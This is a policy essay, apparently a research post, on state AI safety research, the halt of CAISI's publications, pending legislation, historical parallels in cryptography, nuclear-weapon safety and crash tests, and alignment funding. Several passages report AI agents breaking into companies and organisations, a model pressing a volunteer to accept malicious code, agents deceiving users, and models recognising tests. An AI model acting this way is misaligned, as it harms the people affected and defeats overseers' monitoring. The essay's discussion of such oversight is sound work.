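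Officials did have a legitimate reason to worry about publication. Mythos could carry out cyber-attacks, and a report that ranks models by hacking ability might help a criminal choose one. But this is an argument for leaving out some details, and it is less persuasive for models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download and test.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, on the Super Intelligence Force presents model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion. Risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights then get less attention. Alignment research could also get less attention, because an agent that misleads its own user may be a serious alignment failure without being much of a national security threat.

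### What companies keep to themselves

Politics is a weaker argument against government research because companies don't publish freely. A company that reveals a problem may lose customers to one that has the same problem and keeps quiet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company published a measure of how fast its models are improving "despite its competitive sensitivity", and that pausing the training of its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position. It also says the company makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

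Wiblin wants Congress to question AI companies under oath about whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. He would also ask for the experiments behind OpenAI's claim that a new model design did little to reduce people's ability to monitor its models. These are good questions because outsiders have no other reliable way to get answers. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation firms, but the companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them.

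Commercial pressure is fairly predictable. A company will be slow to publish anything that hurts its sales or helps a competitor, and readers can allow for that. Political pressure is harder to predict because it can change with an election, a feud or a new chief of staff. It can also affect work on more developers' models. If Anthropic hides a finding about its own model, OpenAI and UK AISI can still publish their findings, but the June order stopped CAISI's assessments of every developer's models at once.

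On the other hand, citizens have more ways to challenge a government than a company. They can vote, members of Congress can demand answers, and freedom-of-information law gives people a right to many official documents. But that law has not worked well here. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the administration's voluntary framework for testing AI and reached an agreement in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the cyber director's office then declined to produce key documents.

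Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worry that political and industry pressure will combine, and that the White House will suppress findings the technology industry dislikes. The two pressures conflicted in June, when OpenAI urged officials to preserve CAISI's power and give it more resources. OpenAI had its own interests to consider, since it had worked with the centre's scientists since the Biden administration and security officials might be quicker than CAISI to delay a release. Still, lobbying for the centre that tests its models suggests that OpenAI was not trying to avoid scrutiny altogether.

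### Would a law help?

The proposal furthest along is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would write the centre into law, authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and change the centre's name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

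Obernolte offered amendments to raise the funding and remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the funding before the bill went further.

A statute would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the centre or quietly drop its duties. According to Transformer, the added stability might also attract talent. But a bill that mainly secures the centre's existence would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. A president could still remove a director after four days, and officials could still tell staff to stop publishing, unless the law specifically restricted them.

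Moving CAISI out of NIST addresses a possible conflict between the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth and a tester's duty to report that a profitable product is unsafe. The bill asks for a study of whether to make the centre a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War instead. Energy has supercomputing agreements with AI companies and national security experience, so it could probably support better research. But all these departments answer to the same president, and a security department would probably publish less.

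A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would keep the centre in Commerce but let it license the organisations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. This would give companies a reason to listen to CAISI. It would also give anyone who wanted to influence which auditors got a licence more reason to seek control of the centre.

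Fixed terms give directors little protection against a removal like Burns's unless the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, hours after the bureau reported weak employment figures. The bureau still released the next month's figures on schedule.

That suggests a duty to publish might protect research better than a director with job security would. Congress could require CAISI to release a summary of each assessment within, say, 90 days. Any sensible version would need an exception for dangerous information, but if the White House decided what was too dangerous, it could repeat the June halt legally. A better rule would let the centre's scientists propose what to leave out and require anyone who withheld more to explain why to a congressional committee,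 in private if necessary. Under that rule, the temporary halt in June would at least have had an end date.

### After the elections

No outlet appears to have reported a full House vote on H.R. 9363 since June. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, but Republicans keep the Senate until January, according to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*. If the bill doesn't pass before then, it lapses and someone has to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

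The prospects for a CAISI bill in the new Congress look reasonable. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republicans in the House. A bill that only gave CAISI money and a legal basis might avoid a veto, since every Republican on the committee voted for it and Kratsios has said that the centre could use more resources. A duty to publish would be more likely to provoke one, because the White House could no longer decide whether to publish.

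Wiblin suggests putting the money into a bill that the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could also ask Davies, when they question her, to promise that CAISI will publish again. She will soon need their votes for a post whose last holder reportedly ordered the halt. Senator Ron Wyden recently tried similar pressure, placing a hold on a nominee to lead the government's cybersecurity agency until the agency released a report on telecommunications security. The nominee withdrew in April, and by late October Wyden was still waiting for the report.

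## Did state research keep up with industry in other fields?

Governments kept technical findings from the public long before CAISI stopped publishing. In the early 1970s, researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, a foundation of modern computer security. The agency kept the work secret until 1997. The researchers had kept up with industry, but because of the secrecy almost nobody benefited from their being first.

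### Public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key safely, for example by courier. An army can do that, but strangers doing business over a network cannot. Public-key encryption gives each person two keys. They publish one, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keep the other secret, which unlocks it.

The best-known version is RSA, named after the initials of its three inventors at MIT. Suppose the recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, multiplies them to get 33, and publishes 33 along with the number 3. To send the number 4, somebody cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient then raises 31 to the power of a private number, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper could work out the 7 by splitting 33 into its primes, but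 nobody knows a fast way to do this when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

James Ellis of the intelligence agency GCHQ proposed the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973 that was essentially RSA. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found the technique that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published in 1976. The Americans knew nothing of this work, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US government profile. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) describes how GCHQ announced its claim in December 1997.

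The claim rests on GCHQ's own papers, and GCHQ released two of the earliest only years later, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. But Diffie, who had the most credit to lose, accepted the claim, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

The state was therefore a few years ahead, but companies and the public got the technique from the academics. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, GCHQ itself was reluctant to use the technique because it was unsure whether it was foolproof. Open publication is a good way to settle such doubts, as it was with UK AISI's debate theorem.

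### The cipher with a short key

In the same years, a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM designed a cipher with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

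Coppersmith (1994), who had helped design the cipher, gave the reasons 17 years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He wrote that the team knew by 1974 of a then-unpublished attack called differential cryptanalysis, had built DES to resist it, and was keeping that strength secret.

DES encrypts eight bytes of text at a time in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables. An attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Both messages in a pair are combined with the same key bits, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them: (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b for any key k, where ⊕ marks the bits that differ. The attacker therefore knows the difference going into a table without knowing the key. If the table usually turns that difference into one particular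 output difference, the attacker can predict how the difference will spread through the rounds. The attacker can then work out part of the key from a pair that matches the prediction.

IBM's designers chose tables in which any one prediction is right for at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs, or a quarter of them. They also made differences spread quickly, so that a prediction has to be right for an average of at least 1.6 tables a round. An attacker has to get through at least 12 rounds this way, or about 19 tables. If the tables behave independently, the whole prediction is right for at most one in 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) pairs.

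Coppersmith was defending his own work, but independent evidence supports his account. Biham and Shamir rediscovered the attack and reported in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that it was faster than trying every key only for versions of DES with up to 15 rounds, while the full cipher has 16. According to Coppersmith, their later attack on the full cipher needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, which he considered infeasible.

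But the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Removing a bit halves the number of possible keys. A machine that tried a billion keys a second would need about 585 years to try every 64-bit key, 2.3 years for 56 bits and just over three days for 48.

The NSA protects American communications and also reads foreign ones. A cipher that resists a clever attack but can be broken with enough computing power would suit an agency that has both jobs and more computers than its rivals. The design doesn't prove that the NSA reasoned this way, but the agency's attitude to publication is consistent with it. After discussions with the NSA, the designers kept their reasons secret, because revealing the attack would have deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries.

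Because of that secrecy, other designers did not know about the attack and could not defend against it. Around 1990, academics used the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. An intelligence agency could face a similar choice over alignment. If its researchers found a way to make almost any AI agent deceive its user, they could protect their own government's systems and keep the flaw secret, because rival governments' agents would have it too.

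### Bombs that must not go off by accident

Nuclear weapons had no commercial market, so a government laboratory could hardly fall behind industry. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico engineers much of the American bomb apart from the nuclear explosive. A Honeywell subsidiary currently runs Sandia under contract to the Energy Department, so the lab's work falls somewhere between in-house and funded research.

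In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. The fall triggered or damaged three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single low-voltage switch kept it from exploding. Sandia engineer Weaver notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that shorted wires had sometimes closed such switches in flight.

In 1968 the Pentagon set a limit on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, of one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in any accident. Sandia's new safety department concluded that nobody could calculate such odds from past accidents, because there had been too few and the next might be quite different. Its engineers burned and crushed components to see what would happen, and found that melted circuit boards could carry current to places where it should never go. They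 then designed weapons around parts whose failure they could predict:

- A barrier surrounds the detonators and the parts that fire them, and keeps stray electricity out.
- The arming signal has to pass through a *strong link*, a mechanical switch that stays open if an accident damages it. It closes only when it receives a long, specific pattern that is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong one locks the switch permanently.
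- A hot enough fire would eventually destroy the barrier and the strong link. A *weak link* is a part that the weapon cannot explode without, made with a material that melts at a much lower temperature. The bomb therefore goes dead before its protection fails.

Engineers combine several such systems to meet the standard of one in a million. If two systems each fail in one accident in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in one accident in a million. But if one accident in 50,000 involves something that defeats both, the true figure is at least 20 in a million, or 20 times what the standard allows.

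The engineers had worked out the principles within about two years, but building them into bombs took far longer. A nuclear weapon must always work when needed and never go off otherwise. Commanders cared more about the weapon working, and every new safety device was one more part that could fail in a war. Sandia's staff were also tactless at times. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtained Sandia's records, they called an earlier safety sensor a "goofproofer", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

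New weapons were easier to change because Sandia had to approve them. Bob Peurifoy, who became its director of weapon development in 1973, refused to approve any that lacked the new devices.

Sandia had no such power over bombs already in service. In November 1974 its vice president Glenn Fowler wrote to officials that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed refitting or retiring. The main response was a joint study of the whole stockpile. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, praises the study's technical quality, partly because the armed services and laboratories chose staff for their competence. But Stevens, who had led Sandia's safety department, thought the official reaction was mostly a way to delay.

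His colleagues mounted their burned components on a board and showed it in a briefing to anyone who would come. About 5,000 people had seen the briefing by 1990. One of the first was Donald Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who by then chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the laboratories. He was furious.

It eventually took outside pressure to get action. Senator John Glenn became interested, Sandia's directors testified before Congress, and the *Washington Post* exposed the problem. At the end of 1990, 16 years after Fowler's letter, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney permanently barred one of the worrying weapons, a missile with the W69 warhead, from bombers on peacetime alert. Even then, only half the stockpile had the new safety design.

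Dissent was more effective before a weapon entered service. Army crews were going to practise with the Pershing II missile by running the launch countdown to one second before take-off. Stevens feared that somebody could turn an exercise into a real launch and formally dissented. An Army captain who had worked at Sandia then found a remedy, a device in the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal.

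A laboratory that looks for dangers also has an interest in finding more of them. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, argued that American weapons were by then safe from accidental nuclear explosion, and that the pursuit of perfect safety guaranteed large budgets without clear results. He wrote after the least safe weapons were gone, so his argument is a poor objection to Fowler's letter, but it works better as a warning about any public institute whose budget depends on how alarming its findings are.

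### Crash tests

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an American regulator, has crash-tested new car models since 1978. Carmakers know far more than NHTSA about building cars, but its tests are still useful because it only has to measure what happens when a car hits a wall. According to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), each year NHTSA tests models that are expected to sell well or that have changed in ways that affect safety, and publishes a rating of one to five stars.

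The fullest estimate of what published crash-test ratings achieve is for a private programme. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded non-profit, began its own crash tests in 1995 to push carmakers beyond the federal tests. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimate in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* that design changes made in response to the institute's tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024.

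They first compare death rates in vehicles that the institute rated "good" with death rates in the rest. The proportion by which the good ones are safer is the effectiveness, E. They then estimate the lives saved in a year as

D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G),

where D is the number of deaths that year, G is the share of rated vehicles with a good rating, and G₀ is that share in the first year they count. For belted occupants in side crashes, E was 0.47. If 1,000 such people died in a year, and the share of good vehicles had risen from 10% to 90%, the formula would give about 650 lives saved.

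The calculation assumes that the share of good vehicles would never have risen without the ratings. This overstates the ratings' effect, because federal rules and technology were changing too. Schumacher and colleagues try to allow for this by comparing only vehicles with similar airbags and stability control, from the years just before federal rules required them. They work for the institute whose programme they are assessing, and their paper is a preprint.

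In its own count of lives saved, NHTSA credits its ratings only for their first few years, because it attributes later gains to particular technologies such as airbags. The ratings may also have contributed to those later gains, since a bad rating may be the reason a manufacturer fitted airbags.

Carmakers can also design for the test. *The New Car Assessment Program* (Hackney and Kahane, 1995) mentions long-standing concerns that a car's structure might suit the government's 35 mph test but perform badly in other crashes. The insurers' institute studied how people were dying in vehicles it had rated good, and in 2012 it added a test in which only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. In 2017 it added the same test for the passenger's side, to make sure manufacturers strengthened both sides.

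The government programme has been slower to change. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) kept the 35 mph frontal test, though with new dummies and injury criteria. The Center for Auto Safety (2022), a consumer group, complained of "a wall of 4 and 5 stars" that no longer helped buyers choose. Congress had ordered an update in 2021, which Consumer Reports said would take effect for 2026 models.

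### What made the difference

| Case | Who knew most | Who controlled the technology | What the state published | When users benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | GCHQ, by a few years | GCHQ, until academics rediscovered it | Nothing until 1997 | After academics published in 1976 |
| DES | IBM and probably the NSA | IBM, then anyone | The cipher, but not the design reasons | From 1977 |
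| Nuclear weapon safety | Sandia | The armed services | Very little | New weapons first, older ones by about 1990 |
| Car safety | Carmakers | Carmakers | Test results | Within a few years of each new test |

GCHQ and Sandia led because they worked on things the state owned or bought, and because people who wanted to do that work had few other places to go. Neither condition ensured that the results reached anyone. The car safety regulator had neither advantage, but it published its findings and could set binding standards. Some details of a bomb would not have been safe to publish, but even there the press and Congress had to learn of the problem before the Pentagon finished dealing with it.

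Frontier AI is most like the car industry, because private companies own the technology and employ most of the experts. But anyone can buy a car and crash-test it, while testing an AI model before release, or without its safeguards, requires the company's permission. The American government has not yet forced companies to allow such testing. ABC News reports that in September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", and that his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

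AI also changes much faster than cars do. Schumacher and colleagues start counting lives saved in 1999 because carmakers needed time to respond to a test from 1995. If the length of task AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 4,000-fold in four years. Companies could respond faster too, because a developer can retrain a model more quickly than a carmaker can retool a factory. But a public institute that changed its tests as slowly as NHTSA would be measuring systems nobody used any more.

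A more basic difference is that nobody agrees on what to measure in alignment. NHTSA changes its ratings only if an objective test procedure exists, and many questions about alignment would fail that requirement. Researchers can also check crash ratings against deaths on real roads. Schumacher and colleagues report that in head-on crashes between two vehicles of the same type, the driver of a vehicle rated good had 74% lower odds of dying than the driver of one rated poor. Across all crashes the estimate was 34%, and the margin of error included no benefit, so even this validation is imperfect. Validating tests of AI agents is much harder, because people who have been deceived may never find out. Newer AI models may also recognise when somebody is testing them, which a car can't do.

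Sandia's engineers didn't have good statistics either, so they relied on parts that fail predictably. AI control researchers are trying something similar with models. But unlike a fire, a capable model might search for gaps in a barrier. Two AI monitors trained on similar data could also miss the same attack, so their developers could not multiply the failure rates to estimate how often both would fail.

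## If companies and governments already attract attention, does more state effort help?

NHTSA's crash tests were useful even though carmakers employed most of the experts. People who think AI already gets enough attention doubt that more state effort would help in the same way. They may think that companies and governments already attract funding and talented people, so an extra pound would do more good if it went to independent researchers. Or they may think that voters, journalists and politicians already watch companies and governments closely, so neither more state research nor more rules would change much.

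### Who spends what

Nobody publishes a reliable total for alignment research funding. The best figures are for philanthropy. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder, and it gives its commitments in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* covers ten smaller funders. The table compares these figures with the budgets of the British and American institutes.

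| Spender | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 (expected) | Over $1 billion | The same |
| Ten other philanthropic funders | 2025 | About $150 million | AI safety, broadly defined |
| Ten other philanthropic funders | 2026 (expected) | About $780 million | AI safety, broadly defined |
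| UK AISI | 2025/26 | £66 million (about $88 million) | All its work |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million | All its work, without a temporary loan |

Many of the bulletin's figures are guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Its totals also include much that isn't alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the 2026 figure, and its programme on AI resilience also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

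The definition matters more than the double counting. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is 14 times Transformer's estimate of its spending on technical alignment and oversight alone. The narrower figure must have risen a lot since then, because Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Irving's new organisation, Resolution. That grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

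*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which catalogues individual grants and programmes up to June 2026, claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It attributes $159 million to UK AISI, $74 million to ARIA, and about $76 million to Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation together. But its total for all funders from 2024 to mid-2026 is about $335 million, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in 2025 alone. The catalogue must be missing a lot of philanthropic money, and governments are probably well behind philanthropy again.

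Company spending is the largest gap in the data. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. But this method counts a short blog post the same as a year's research, and Anthropic may just be publishing more about its products. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, concluded from rough headcounts that investment in safety staff looked negligible.

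Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since moved dozens of technical employees, and then more than 100 others, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. If they earn what the company advertises for alignment researchers in San Francisco, 100 of them cost $35–50 million a year before equity and computing power. One company may therefore be spending as much each year on the staff it moved as all the Alignment Project's grants combined, although only some of these people will work on alignment.

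EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that 2,000 to 3,500 people work full-time on AI safety worldwide, at a cost of $550 million to $1.3 billion. The cost estimate does not separate alignment from other safety work.

### Why companies may spend too little

Wallsten, Lam and Lovin (2025), in *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, found it hard to believe that AI as a whole suffered from underinvestment that government should correct, and thought companies might even have invested too much. They still supported public research, because it benefits the wider economy, and wanted NIST to develop ways of measuring AI. These positions are compatible because companies can overspend on AI in general while spending too little on making it reliable.

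Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and it is hard to keep it from those who haven't paid. A published alignment method is one. Suppose a method costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five companies $4 million. Together they would save $20 million, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $6 million, so each would rather wait for a rival to do it. A government can pay the $10 million and publish the result.

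The example also shows that a government needn't develop the method if it would save one company $12 million, because that company will then develop it whatever its rivals do. As AI companies grow, this becomes true of more methods, and Anthropic has published some of its own. Companies have less reason to pay to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers, such as the volunteer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code.

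Some findings also hurt the company that makes them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reports that in October three researchers said OpenAI had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". That is only their side, but a company can discourage research into its own failures without banning it.

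The usual reply is that safe products sell. Few customers would give an agent access to their email if it might deceive them, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption. Investors may also value safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it delayed training a new model by at least six weeks for safety reasons, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, is weak evidence, but it shows that a delay doesn't have to scare shareholders.

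This reply works for failures that customers notice and dislike. But customers may enjoy a model that flatters them, and they can't tell whether a model behaves well only when somebody is testing it. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons to fix ordinary unreliability, and weaker ones to look for rare or hidden failures. OpenAI accepted part of this argument when it backed the Alignment Project and called for "independent teams", according to Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026).

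### When public money only raises pay

Even if companies spend too little, public money may crowd out private research instead of adding to it. If researchers are scarce and take years to train, a new funder has to hire them away from other employers.

How much of an increase in spending goes to higher pay rather than more research depends on the elasticity of supply, e, the percentage by which the amount of research work rises when pay rises by 1%. Total spending is pay multiplied by the amount of work. If pay rises by a small percentage w, work rises by e × w, and spending rises by about (1 + e) × w. So if spending rises by g, pay rises by about g/(1 + e), and the rest buys more work. For example, if spending rises by 10% and e is 0.5, pay rises by about 6.7% and work by about 3.3%.

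Suppose 1,000 alignment researchers each earn $200,000, and a government adds $20 million to the $200 million that others already spend. Pay rises to about $213,000. The government hires 94 people, but the other employers, whose budgets haven't changed, can now afford only 938. Although the government can truthfully announce 94 new posts, the field has gained only 32 researchers, because the government took the other 62 from other employers.

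The result depends heavily on e:

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay | Rise in research work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.14 | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The two lowest figures come from *Defensive Hiring*, which used American patents from 1970 to 2019 and the stock market's valuation of them. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents in that field rose by 0.14%. For the years from 1996, the figure was 0.07%. But inventors who work for a company may receive little of their patents' value, so they might respond more strongly to a rise in their own pay.

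Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared American federal research spending with scientists' and engineers' wages in a government household survey. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), the data ran from 1968 to 1994. Much of the federal money in those years was for defence, and pay rose most in occupations close to defence work, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such gains, so a general rise in engineers' pay is less likely to explain the gains.

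Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30–50% too high, because they treat higher wages as extra research. Companies without federal contracts also had to pay more for the same engineers. Forbes ASAP says that most of the money went on higher salaries, whereas Goolsbee wrote "a significant fraction" in his own summary.

### When public money attracts private money

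In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found what looks like the opposite. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to a 5–6% rise in privately funded research in the same industry or company. They studied 26 industries in OECD countries (mostly rich ones) over 23 years, and French companies from 1980 to 2015.

Governments may favour industries that are about to grow anyway, so a simple comparison would not have shown whether public research spending raises private spending. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in national defence research budgets, which depend on wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government. They divided each change among industries in fixed proportions, so that a rise in the budget affected aerospace much more than textiles. They then measured how private spending responded to the changes in public spending predicted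 by this method. They estimate that in American aerospace in 2002, about $3 billion of public defence research led companies to spend another $1.9 billion of their own.

Both findings can be true. Moretti and colleagues measured research spending, so part of the private increase could be the higher wages that Goolsbee found. Wages probably don't explain all of it, because Moretti and colleagues also found that the extra private research raised productivity, though their best estimates for the French companies were too imprecise to confirm this. They caution that their results don't show that defence research is the most efficient way to encourage innovation.

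In their account, public money can attract private money for three reasons. It can pay for a laboratory or training that a company then uses for its own projects. It can produce knowledge that other companies build on. Or it can help companies that cannot borrow. The last reason hardly applies to Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public. The other two apply better, since any developer can use the models that UK AISI released after its sandbagging study, or build on its work on debate.

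Britain's public funding may not have attracted OpenAI's £5.6 million gift to the Alignment Project, because OpenAI could have given the same sum to another alignment fund if Britain hadn't set one up. Alignment research also lacks an advantage of defence research, where a company that helps design a fighter jet can hope to sell hundreds of them to the government.

### Where an extra pound does most

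Goolsbee's result seems the better guide to hiring experienced alignment researchers. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the organisations it funds to pay more to compete for talent. A government that enters this market with more money will mostly raise salaries.

When an economist or other academic switches to alignment, the field gains a researcher without another alignment team losing one. The Alignment Project had more than 800 applications for its 60 awards. Some philanthropists are also trying to recruit from other fields. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

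In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, Romer (2001) asked whether governments should pay for more scientists or for more scientific work. For alignment, the case for paying to bring in new people is stronger, if they stay. Training takes years, so established specialists who can switch fields quickly are especially valuable if powerful AI arrives soon.

The argument for leaving the next pound to independent researchers was much stronger a few years ago. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent $10–50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Even if half of the $1.8 billion that philanthropists expect to give in 2026 is double-counted or goes to other causes, the remaining $900 million is 18 times Ord's upper figure. The best independent groups now have plenty of money, though people the large funders have never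 heard of may not.

Independent researchers also keep taking jobs at the companies. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, lists economists and philosophers who left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical professor in those subjects. But Hashim thinks seeing how the companies work may be even more tempting than the pay. A public institute with pre-release access can give researchers some of that inside view, which an ordinary grant can't.

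State money also protects the field against losing a donor. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the philanthropic funding expected for 2026, and most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The FTX Future Fund gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, then shut down when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return their grants. Government support can also be unreliable, as CAISI's staff have experienced, but governments and private donors are unlikely to fail for the same reasons at the same time.

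The argument about money is a good reason for governments not to compete for the same few experts. But they can still help alignment research by bringing in newcomers and providing access that philanthropists cannot buy.

### What attention can't see

AI already gets public attention. In one poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress in the November 2026 US midterms, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. Voters in ten states also decided local questions about data centres, and they backed new restrictions or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 with complete counts.

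Most of that attention has little to do with alignment. The campaigns against data centres were mainly about noise, electricity bills and the environment. The Center for AI Safety points out that companies can build elsewhere, or improve their models with better algorithms without building any. Blocking a data centre also doesn't show whether a model deceives its users.

Attention can also rise quickly from a low base. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the data analyst David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week in the autumn as in the previous year, but it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues. Members of Congress crowded into a meeting with Nate Soares, who campaigns about the danger of human extinction from AI, and asked him how much time they had and what they should do. These are reasonable questions, but answering them requires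 research.

People outside the companies find out about some failures, but usually late or by accident. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, noticed that somebody had broken into its systems in July 2026, and OpenAI established only later that its own agents were responsible. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research organisation Transluce saw tactics similar to those of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute the attempts to them. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. No outsider could have done that review without the company's records.

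Outsiders can learn more about an AI company when it gives them access to its data and staff. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and interview staff. METR then estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Journalists and voters without that access could not have measured this, even by watching Anthropic for years.

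Attention may still influence companies. Anthropic delayed its training run and transferred its staff after months of public alarm, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He also called for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. If the head of one of the world's most closely watched companies thinks outsiders need to see more, the existing scrutiny is probably not enough. More publicity is unlikely to help much, but public researchers who can read the companies' records might.

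### Publishing what a state learns

A state's own AI programmes can be even harder to watch than a company's, especially if they are secret. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* predicts that states will take over the development of the most powerful AI, and proposes that they publish their alignment methods while keeping their capabilities private. They would release the code, training procedures, evaluations and results of attempts to break their systems, in enough detail for others to reproduce them.

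Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive answers. If it keeps the method secret, its rivals go on using less reliable systems, and one of them could still lose control of its AI. If it publishes the method, its rivals' systems become safer too, and the United States keeps its lead because the method doesn't help anyone train a more powerful model. The proposal therefore claims that publication has no strategic downside.

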